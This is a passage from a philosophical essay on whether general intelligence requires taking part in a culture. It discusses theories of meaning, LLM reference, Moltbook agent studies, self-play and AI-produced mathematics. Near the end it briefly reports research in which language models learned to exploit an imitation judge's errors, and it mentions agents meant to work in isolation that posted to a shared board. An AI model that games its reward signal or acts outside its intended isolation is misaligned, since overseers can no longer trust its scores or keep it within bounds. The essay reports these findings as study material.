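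None of this makes AGI impossible. Negarestani's book is largely about what it would take to build one, and a single machine that joined an existing community of speakers could have the right form. But his argument depends on Brandom's view of concepts, so it shares that view's difficulty. He also reserves the term "general intelligence" for beings that exchange reasons. If generality is measured by the range of tasks a system can do, he would still need to explain why a machine that had never exchanged reasons with anyone couldn't do them.

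### How much company does a thinker need?

Even philosophers who think a mind needs other minds disagree about whether those others must be present, or whether it is enough that they once were or could be.

| View | What company it requires | Could a machine think after losing all contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's Wittgenstein | People whose standards we can apply to the thinker | Yes, if we would judge it by our standards |
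| Davidson, as Verheggen reads him | At least one partner with whom the thinker has talked about a shared world | Yes, if it had such conversations earlier |
| Brandom | Others who hold the thinker to its commitments | Unclear |
| Blackburn | None | Yes |

Montminy (2003) argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulation. Crusoe might have this capacity without ever meeting anyone. A machine that had learned everything in a simulated world might have it too, if it could later learn to talk with us.

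Verheggen's stronger version still does not require a culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes "communitarian" views, on which a speaker must mean what some community means, from "interpersonalist" views, on which a speaker need only have used words to communicate with others. She defends an interpersonalist view. Two castaways who worked out a language together would satisfy it, and perhaps two robots would too. The participation claim requires more, since two speakers are hardly a community.

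### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

An LLM that has learned only from text has never seen an apple, so some people conclude that its word "apple" can't be about apples. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with externalism, the view that what a word refers to can depend on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended this view earlier, Kripke in his work on names.

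In their main example, Luke has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic to be incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke can refer to Peano because, unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they can still talk about elms because they rely on experts to identify them.

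A model trained on Luke's sentence also learns from words with a history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model doesn't need experience of Peano to refer to him, but it must belong to the speech community. They leave open whether it does. Their main worry is that a speaker may have to intend, at least implicitly, to use a name as others do. They think some models may come to meet such a condition, and they warn against demanding more of a model than of a child.

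*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses this worry by citing Kripke's requirement that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A speaker could have this intention while knowing almost nothing about Peano, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that a system without any intentions can refer. This seems right, so the dispute depends on whether models have intentions, which externalism alone can't decide. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald take a third position. They think models are outside our speech community but their words refer anyway, because the models are sensitive to whether the text they learned from was intelligible.

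Luke joins a community just by reading one line. If reading is enough, a model that learned from a fixed archive and never exchanged a message with anybody would already be a member. The participation claim would then add little to the inheritance claim, that an AGI needs a culture's products as input. Mandelkern and Linzen's other example doesn't settle whether reading is enough. Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen for reading and sending messages, seems to be one of us, but he exchanges messages with people as well as reading.

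Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also use externalism to interpret AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). Unlike Mandelkern and Linzen, they think the standard accounts are too closely modelled on human beings to apply to machines without changes. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) adds that externalism itself is only contingently true of our languages. We happen to care where a name came from, and we let experts correct us. If we did neither, the meanings of our words would depend on what was in our heads. So even if our words get their reference through a community, it doesn't follow that every possible mind needs one. Davidson's argument was meant to show that every mind does, so it matters whether a lone creature can discover its own mistakes.

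It also doesn't follow that a model thinks just because its words refer to things. An encyclopedia can contain sentences about Peano without having thoughts about him.

### Thoughts and tasks

The arguments of Davidson and Kripke's Wittgenstein concern what words and thoughts mean, not what a system can learn and do. An accountant who uses a machine to add up invoices gets the same total whether the machine means plus, means nothing, or means a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers no invoice will contain.

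Blackburn notes that two calculators can be physically identical even though one is a faulty adding machine and the other correctly computes a strange function, because their designers intended different things. People can therefore judge a machine's performance by their own standards even if the machine has none. He thinks a calculator could also be disposed to withdraw and replace some of its answers, which would at least begin to give it a standard of its own.

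Showing that a solitary machine couldn't have general intelligence in the practical sense requires a further premise, that nothing can do the full range of human tasks without having thoughts. Davidson's own Swampman is a counterexample. A defender might reply that Swampman came about by a miracle, and that real systems acquire such abilities only by growing up among others. The sociologist Harry Collins makes a similar claim about socialisation. It may be true, but it concerns how abilities arise, and experiments with machines can count against it.

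A few tasks require other people by their nature. Nobody can make a binding promise or testify in court unless others accept that person as someone they can hold to their word. Brandom's account explains this well. A machine that had lost all contact with people couldn't do these things, however clever it was. Neither could a judge alone on a desert island, but we wouldn't say the judge had become less intelligent.

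## Do artificial agents take part in a culture?

Some sociologists think that people acquire many of their abilities only by belonging to a society, and that machines will lack those abilities until they belong to one too.

### Collins on socialisation

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, has argued for this view for decades. In BCS's *Artifictional intelligence*, an interview about his book of the same name, he says that human intelligence is essentially collective, whereas AI builders try to reproduce a brain. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) compares a person to a thermometer, since how someone speaks depends on the society around them, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it.

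Collins doesn't think a machine needs a body. He believes that people who spend long enough talking with experts can learn to pass as experts without doing the work themselves. He tested this on himself after years among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In 2006, most of the physicists who compared his written answers with a specialist's could not tell which were his.

Collins thinks the trouble with LLMs is where they learn language and in what order. Children pick up speech and basic moral ideas at home, reading and some technical ideas at school, and specialist knowledge at university or work. An LLM starts partway through the school stage, with the internet. Collins speculates that babies get their first idea of truth from hearing their parents always use the same name for the same thing. If a rattle were a "rattle" one day and a "dog" the next, a baby might never learn to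 name anything. On the internet, cranks and experts look much alike. Collins thinks that even a conscious human newborn who could somehow read would form no stable picture of the world if it started life there.

This might explain why an early version of ChatGPT gave Collins a list of six books he had supposedly written, one of which did not seem to exist. But the order of learning may matter less for machines than for children. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, teams trained models on no more words than a child hears by about age 13, and those that ordered the text from easy to hard mostly gained little. The challenge mainly tested language skills, though, so it is weak evidence about moral sense.

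Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the argument to research. Their clearest example of knowledge that nobody could have read is how to build a type of gas laser. Early builders who worked from circuit diagrams stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which was essential, but the reason became widely known only later. So a community can know how to do something before it is written down. The example doesn't show that people can learn such things only from others, since a builder working alone might also have found the right layout by trying several.

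Knowing what to ignore is harder to replace. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper which argued that their standard detectors could not work. They all declined to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the paper looked like a typical crank attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within small groups of experts, which LLMs cannot access.

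A search of publication records could supply several of those reasons, as the paper partly concedes. But in 2016 Collins and two colleagues ran four papers through the automatic filters of a large physics preprint server, and the filters could not fully separate papers that experts take seriously from papers they don't. Those filters were much cruder than a modern LLM, so the test would be worth repeating with one.

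### Edmonds and the long Turing test

Bruce Edmonds, who builds computer models of societies, reached a similar conclusion from Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. In "The Constructability of Artificial Intelligence" (2000), he treated it as a test of whether a machine can fill a social role. A short chat tests little of this, but over months a friend or colleague would mention experiences they had shared with the machine and expect it to have changed as a result. Edmonds concluded that nobody could design such a machine entirely in advance, and that it would have to spend a long time becoming part of a society.

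Edmonds argued that even if the brain's workings are computable, and some program would therefore pass the test, engineers may not be able to construct that program according to a plan. This is a good argument against hoping to write the program by hand. But engineers find an LLM's weights by training it on text that a society produced, rather than writing them by hand, so Edmonds's argument does not rule out getting much of the way to passing the test without acculturation.

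Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. The model had instructions to play a character, and the test was shorter than the one Edmonds had in mind.

### Products and process

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, most clearly states the distinction behind these objections: current models have the products of cultural transmission but take no part in the process. A model may have been trained on centuries of court judgments, but it has never decided a dispute and then seen later judges cite its opinion or explain why that opinion did not apply. Bakshi, who works at a law firm, thinks this difference may matter to general intelligence, but grants that it is harder to show that participation is necessary than that the products are. He also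 acknowledges that he is generalising from humans alone.

He proposes to gauge a system's capacity for cultural transmission partly by how well it generalises from a few examples to new domains. This test doesn't measure participation in a culture, because a model that had never interacted with anyone could do well on it.

Whether artificial agents take part in a culture is easier to judge by checking for particular features of human participation. People change when others correct them, follow norms that others enforce, add work that others build on, and have something to lose.

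### Learning from correction

Since a chatbot's weights stay fixed, a user's correction outlasts the conversation only if something saves it. Bakshi accepts that memory files are now routine but does not count them, because the model's own representation of the world stays the same. This seems too strict, because a system that always consults a note when it matters behaves as if it had learned. In practice, though, the system may not find the right note. Developers also train new versions on people's ratings of earlier answers, so a series of models can learn from correction even if no single copy does.

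Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, offers a chance to see whether agents learn from one another. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments and votes. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million registered agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, so over a million agents had probably never posted. Many agents are also used elsewhere, for instance as coding tools or personal assistants.

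Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether agents moved towards the kind of post that others had liked. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and looked at its next ten posts. If $d$ is the distance in meaning between the averages of two sets of posts, the agent's progress is

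$$\big[d(\text{next}, \text{worst}) - d(\text{now}, \text{worst})\big] - \big[d(\text{next}, \text{best}) - d(\text{now}, \text{best})\big].$$

An agent that moved 0.03 further from its unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to its popular ones would score 0.08. The actual scores centred on zero and looked almost the same when Li and colleagues shuffled the votes at random.

After commenting on someone else's post, agents also did not, on average, write posts that were closer in meaning to it. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting with the 20 it wrote afterwards.

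No agent kept a leading position either. Li and colleagues mapped who replied to whom each day and ranked agents by the attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents. Only a handful stood out on any day, and they were not the same ones from day to day. The turnover is more informative than the small number, because the method sets the cutoff at the largest gap in the ranking, which tends to fall near the top.

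These results don't rule out that agents can influence each other. The paper appeared within a month of Moltbook's launch, which is little time for anyone to become socialised. Its tests of votes and comments use chance as the baseline, so we can't tell from them how far people on Reddit would move by the same measure. The tests also track what agents write about, so they could miss an agent that took someone's advice on fixing a program but kept posting about the same subjects.

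*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found a different result. Agents posted more after one of their posts had received many upvotes, and what they wrote then drifted away from the character they had declared. Both studies could be right, since an agent can post more without posting more of what others liked. Agents may also have had little to learn from the votes, because *Form Without Function* (2026) found that votes on Moltbook carry little signal and that much of the engagement is automatic.

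### Keeping to norms

The best-known experiment on norms among LLM agents used a far simpler setting. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published "Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations" in 2025. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 had to choose a name from a list of ten without communicating. They gained points if they chose the same one and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its last five rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

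Two agents that pick at random match one time in ten. But the groups settled on a single name that nearly every agent used, and this also happened with 200 agents and with a list of 26 names. No agent could see the whole group or was told to bring about general agreement.

The agents also settled on some names far more often than others, even when they had shown no preference for them at the start. A slight bias in how agents respond to success or failure could produce this difference. If each round raised the odds of one name over another by 10 per cent, the odds would grow about 17-fold after 30 rounds ($1.1^{30} \approx 17.4$). Testing a single agent before the game would not reveal which name the group is likely to choose.

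Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to that name, though the number needed varied greatly between models. The agents were therefore responding to each other, at least within the game.

A convention about names needs no enforcement, because anyone who breaks it loses points immediately. Many human norms do need it, because people may gain by breaking them unless others object. *MoltNet* reports that agents adopted the customs of particular Moltbook communities and objected when others broke them. *Form Without Function* found less evidence of this. Agents hardly ever argued, and they largely ignored soft guidance in their instructions, though hard limits changed their behaviour overnight. The two findings may be compatible, since an agent can object to a breach without arguing for long,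 and *MoltNet* also found that agents tend to drop a conflict rather than escalate it. But some of a community's apparent influence may come from whoever writes the agents' instructions.

### Work that others build on

*TerraLingua* (2026) tests whether LLM agents build up a culture. The agents live on a grid, where they search for food, trade energy, talk and reproduce. They have limited lifespans, but the texts they write stay on the grid for others to read, copy and change.

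The simulation began with only agents and basic resources. Over time, agents developed cooperative norms, divided up work, tried to set up governments and wrote texts that built on earlier ones and branched into families. Leaving texts in place supported more complex behaviour and more cooperation. Some runs turned out very differently from others, and *TerraLingua* traces the differences to particular inventions and ways of organising.

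A family of texts shows that later authors used earlier work, but not that they improved it. Tomasello's ratchet effect requires later texts to help agents do better. To show that the improvement required a society, it must also exceed what a single long-lived agent could achieve by revising its own notes. Another LLM, which the paper calls the AI Anthropologist, interpreted what happened. It took no part in the simulation, but it learned from much the same human writing as the agents, so it might too readily interpret a list of rules as a government.

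AI systems have also contributed to human traditions. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose programs and tests them automatically, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. About a month later, three French researchers built on this result much as they would have built on a colleague's, publishing an equivalent method that avoids complex numbers. AlphaEvolve did not argue with them or decide what to work on next, so it did only part of what a mathematician does in a research community.

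### Something to lose

Agents in *TerraLingua* can run out of energy and die, but most AI agents have nothing comparable at stake. When people try to enforce what a machine has said, they usually hold its owner responsible. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

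*Form Without Function* suggests that social life on Moltbook is hollow partly because the agents have no real goals, lasting memory or social motives. Agents with a task may behave differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work in isolation had posted messages on a shared board.

Having something to lose helps explain why people take part in a culture and why others can trust their promises. It is less clear that such stakes make anyone more intelligent, since a retired mathematician with no career to advance can still prove theorems.

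### Are the agents just imitating us?

LLMs are trained on many accounts of people forming clubs, making rules and falling out, so a group of them might imitate a society without influencing one another. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) favour using groups of LLM agents to study lifelike systems, but they also say that research on how such groups form norms depends on what the models learned in training.

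In 2025, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg made a sharper version of this objection to the name-choosing experiment, arguing that the models had recognised a well-known game from their training text and reproduced its usual outcome. Ashery and colleagues replied that such contamination is a concern but does not rule out real group dynamics.

The objection explains only part of the result. A model could have read that players in such games tend to agree, and that repeating a name that has just succeeded works well. But nothing it read could have shown which of ten names this particular group would settle on. Copies of one model might agree because they share a favourite, but they also reached agreement when their first choices showed no shared favourite.

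Children also begin by imitating, so imitation is not evidence against participation in a culture. Participation depends on whether an agent would have acted differently if the others had. The agents in the naming game would have done so, since a determined minority could change what the rest did. On Moltbook, most agents' posts would apparently have been much the same whichever other agents were there.

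### Could a machine be brought up in a society?

None of these critics claims to have found something that machines can never have. In slides for a 2016 talk, Collins wrote that computers won't mimic human performance "until they can be embedded in social life". He now allows that a model might acquire the equivalent of a childhood if it understood speech and recognised objects well enough. Edmonds proposed ways to build a machine that could grow into a member of a society, though he doubted whether the result should still count as artificial. Bakshi says he is not arguing that AGI is impossible.

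Some of the gaps on Moltbook look easy to close. *Form Without Function* attributes the amount of spam and the rate of comments to the agents' instructions, which their operators can rewrite. But it traces the agents' flattering tone and similar vocabulary to the models themselves, so changing these traits would take new training.

Collins and Thorne worry more that socialising machines would be dangerous. Groups of scientists control whom they admit and which claims they take seriously. A model that learned continually from everybody's conversations would have no such protection, and its developers could not check everything it picked up.

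These findings are awkward support for the claim that general intelligence requires participating in a culture. If LLMs are outsiders to every culture, then nothing they can already do, such as translating a novel or writing a working program, requires being an insider. The more convincing the case that LLMs don't participate, the more their successes count against the claim. Collins can reply that work at the frontier of research does require being an insider, because the people there know things they have not yet written down.

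Collins and Thorne imagine an experiment that could test this reply, in which a model that understands speech spends time among gravitational-wave physicists and learns from their conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. They expect that it would also need a broader apprenticeship in physics. But even if the model learned to judge papers as well as the physicists do, that would not be enough to support the participation claim, because recordings of conversations are products of a culture too. The experiment therefore needs a second model that learns from transcripts of the same conversations without joining in. The results would support the claim only if the first model did better, which would be evidence that it had learned something by taking part that it could not have learned from the transcripts.

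## Can an AI system surpass the human culture it learned from?

According to the inheritance claim, any AGI must start from a culture's products, as a model does when it learns physics by talking to physicists or reading transcripts. A student may need teachers and still outdo them, so this claim doesn't imply that a system which learned from a culture can never get beyond what the culture knows, although people often add that it can only rearrange that knowledge.

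### Libraries, markets and language models

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument for such a ceiling. It compares large models of language, images and sound to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and others can use it without learning the details. Similarly, a large model sums up an enormous body of text and lets people rework it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

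Large models learn to reproduce the probabilities of the text they were trained on, so they should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. People and other animals, by contrast, observe a changing world and revise their ideas about it. Farrell and colleagues think that more data and computing power won't give large models this ability. They see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't have it, but in 2025 they thought all such systems were still very far from it. A 2026 follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, still calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

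Farrell and colleagues expect models to find connections between texts that no single person could have noticed. Their view allows for new combinations of what people have written, but it rules out discovering things that the writing doesn't already contain, at least implicitly.

### Three days of Go

AlphaGo Zero, the program that Yudkowsky cited against Chollet, learned Go without using human writing or records of human games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, trained on such records before it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

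The program has a neural network that looks at a position and makes two guesses. One is a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, and the other is a forecast $v$ of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses these guesses to explore about 1,600 continuations. This search gives a better set of probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, $z$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

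$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is smallest when the forecast matches the result, and the second when the network's first guess matches what the search found. The network therefore learns to see at a glance what it previously had to work out, and the next search starts from better guesses and gets further.

DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate expert human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day the self-taught network was the stronger player. The self-taught network rediscovered several standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own variations.

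Go suits this method unusually well because its exact rules determine the winner of every game. Self-play also gives the system an opponent of similar strength. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win a game and so would have nothing to learn from.

Humans still supplied the rules, the goal of winning, the design of the network and the search, and the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. Go is itself a product of culture, but its rules fit on a page. If that is all a culture has to provide, very little inheritance is needed to satisfy the inheritance claim.

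Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a self-taught Go program stronger than any human. It found a way of encircling KataGo's stones that won nearly every game. The amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program in 2023. Copies of KataGo had rarely attacked one another in this way, so they had not learned to defend against a danger that most human players would have seen.

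### A model that sets its own problems

A system that succeeds at one game is still far from able to do the full range of human tasks. In 2021 DeepMind tried to train more general agents in XLand, a simulated world where they learned to play roughly 700,000 different games without human examples. The agents could then play some games that were new to them, including forms of hide and seek. However, they learned no language and could do nothing outside the simulation.

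Andrew Zhao and colleagues applied self-play to reasoning in "Absolute Zero" (2025). Their model invents short programming puzzles and tries to solve them. The model may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check each answer.

The model also earns a reward for setting puzzles of the right difficulty. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction $r$ of its attempts, the reward is $1 - r$, except that a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. A puzzle it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one it always solves earns 0. This keeps the puzzles hard but solvable, much as playing a copy of itself gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of its own strength.

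A model with seven billion weights improved by about 10 percentage points on average across standard tests of programming and mathematics. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although all the puzzles were about programs. The model did slightly better overall than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens, much of it human writing and code. That earlier training was probably essential. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a random game has a winner, but random letters almost never make a working program, so an untrained network would get no useful feedback. Larger starting models also improved more, by 5.7 points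 with 3 billion weights and 13.2 points with 14 billion.

Such training may mostly make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reported in 2025 that original models often caught up with specially trained ones when given hundreds of attempts per problem. Suppose the original model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

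$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994.$$

Researchers at NVIDIA replied that after much longer training, their model could solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many tries it had. So the starting model's abilities do not seem to limit what it can learn to solve, though going beyond them takes a lot more training.

No system has yet refuted the inheritance claim by learning without a culture's products and then handling the full range of human tasks. But our distant ancestors had no culture to inherit, and evolution produced both human brains and the first cultures. If engineers could simulate a similar process, they would have an AGI that did not start from anyone's texts. This suggests that the inheritance claim does not hold for every possible system. However, evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, so it is still sensible to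 start with existing texts.

### What happens when models learn from models

To go beyond human writing, an AI system must at some point learn from what it or other machines have produced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that this can make models much worse, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

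When each model learns only from the previous model's text, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a hundred mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a hundred sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. If none does, a successor that learns only from those sentences cannot recover the fact. The next generation may lose something else, so the text drifts towards what was already common.

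But collapse is avoidable. In one of Shumailov's own experiments, keeping a tenth of the original text made the decline much milder. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. In the simplest case, where they could calculate the result exactly, replacing the data made the model's error $n$ times as large after $n$ rounds. Adding to it multiplied the error by only

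$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2},$$

which never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with small models of text, images and molecules showed the same pattern.

Keeping the original data prevents decay but adds no knowledge. To improve, a system needs a way to tell its better outputs from its worse ones. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games without collapsing, because the rules of Go determined the winner of each game. In the collapse experiments, each model learned from everything the previous one wrote, good or bad. Human skills would also decay if people copied others at random instead of picking out the best performers.

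### Experience or company?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), propose agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. A health agent, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitating people cannot by itself produce much that people don't know.

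In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton are wary of rewards that depend on experts rating an action before anyone has seen its effects, because an agent can't discover a good idea if the raters underestimate it. They also consider an agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago. It might have explained nature by spirits, and it would have needed experiments to escape that way of thinking. Their best working example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

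Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues agree that the bottleneck is new data, but they look for that data in interaction among agents. A learning agent in a small, unchanging world soon finds a routine that works and stops encountering anything new. Other agents keep changing the problem it has to solve. As cheetahs became faster, for example, their prey had to become faster too, which pushed the cheetahs to become faster still. Competition for food also pushes animals to look for sources that others have missed. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope that, with language and institutions, such pressures could make each innovation lead to the next without a designer choosing the direction.

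They acknowledge that little of this works yet. According to their review, learning stalls in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the best players' strategies narrow to a small set. Agents that imitate one another spread skills but don't create them. They knew of no multi-agent system that could keep building on its own innovations, and they only conjecture that one combining all these pressures would do better.

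Their own opening example gives more support to Silver and Sutton. In it, they say that an algorithm trained on everything known before the double-slit experiment, which showed that light passing through two slits behaves like a wave, could not have predicted the outcome. In that case, a thousand such algorithms debating the question could not have predicted it either, but a single agent with a lamp and two slits could have found out. Other agents might have given it a reason to try the experiment, but in science the answer has to come from observing the world.

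### The mathematics of October 2026

An AI system can find new mathematical truths without experiments. Every theorem is implicit in the axioms, so rearranging what people have written down could in principle produce results nobody has thought of.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so if every claim holds up, it fully solved about 234, or 6 per cent, of those it tried. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that none of the results solves a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. But the results include a claimed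 proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would get an "instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

Checking is far from finished. About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript also invalidated two others that relied on it. OpenAI repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues call normal for work at the frontier. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without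 a Lean version will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

Some earlier announcements are reason to be cautious about claims of novelty. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the list had missed. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the key step in a result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. One of the later paper's co-authors still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In September two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their unpublished ideas in its solution of another prize problem, which OpenAI denies.

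Human discoveries also depend heavily on published work. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite studies that use the publications in a field to predict which discoveries independent researchers will make almost simultaneously. Few mathematicians would count as having gone beyond their culture if combining known ideas were not enough.

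These results count against Farrell and colleagues' prediction, but not decisively. A low success rate on open problems is roughly what we would expect from a system that is weakest on novel tasks, although a library catalogue would have solved none of them. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the model is not the kind of system they described, since developers now train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as well as on text. In that case, the limit they describe applies to imitating text, and developers can exceed it wherever answers can be checked.

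### What a proof checker leaves open

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the formal statement expresses the question people were asking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge studied OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The team found that the Lean proof does not match the proof in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem by a different argument.

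A claim about another prize problem has a more serious gap. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University, objects that the official problem description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that the model proved. If so, the model solved an easier problem, even if a computer verified every step of the proof. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but readers can check its objection by comparing the theorem with the wording of the problem.

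Even a correct proof may be of little use to mathematicians who can't read it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found one of the papers so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have rejected it. The essay adds that mathematicians have for centuries established truth by consensus. But consensus is how they find out whether a proof is right, not what makes it right, as Blackburn pointed out about addition. A machine could therefore surpass all human mathematicians at proving theorems without their noticing. In that case, it would not have given them the understanding that many of them consider the point of the subject.

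In other research, the main question often has no automatic checker. Suppose an AI agent does a machine learning study and writes it up. A computer can run the code and confirm that it gives the reported numbers, but an expert has to decide whether the result is a contribution. The agent could therefore do all the engineering well and still produce a paper that no expert thinks is worth publishing.

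| Question | What settles it | What the verdict costs a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who won this game of Go? | The rules | Almost nothing |
| Does this formal proof work? | A proof checker | Usually little |
| Does this drug work? | What happens to patients | Months or years, and the patients' cooperation |
| Is this question worth researching? | Researchers' judgement, and sometimes later results | Other people's time |

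A model can be trained on human judges' past decisions to stand in for them, but Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 why that is risky. They trained language models to score well with an imitation judge, which had been trained on the verdicts of a more reliable one. The imitation judge's scores kept rising, but the reliable judge's scores rose at first and then fell, because the language models had learned to exploit the imitation's mistakes.

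Where a community's judgement sets the standard, a system trying to surpass that community would need new judgements from it. This is a better argument for the participation claim than any appeal to how people learn, but it applies to only some questions. Researchers may dismiss a question as dull and later find that the answer leads to a cure for a disease, which shows that their judgement was wrong. In fields such as fashion or comedy, nothing outside the audience could show that its judgement was wrong, so a machine can do better than any human performer only by the audience's own standard.

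## Do groups of AI agents outperform a single one?

The collective claim, that AGI must consist of many interacting agents, would be false if a single agent could handle the full range of human tasks. No system has clearly done that yet, but researchers have compared groups of LLM agents with single agents on many narrower tasks. A large advantage for groups would make the claim more plausible but would not prove it, because better models may not need to work in groups even if today's models benefit from it.

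### Five agents or five attempts?

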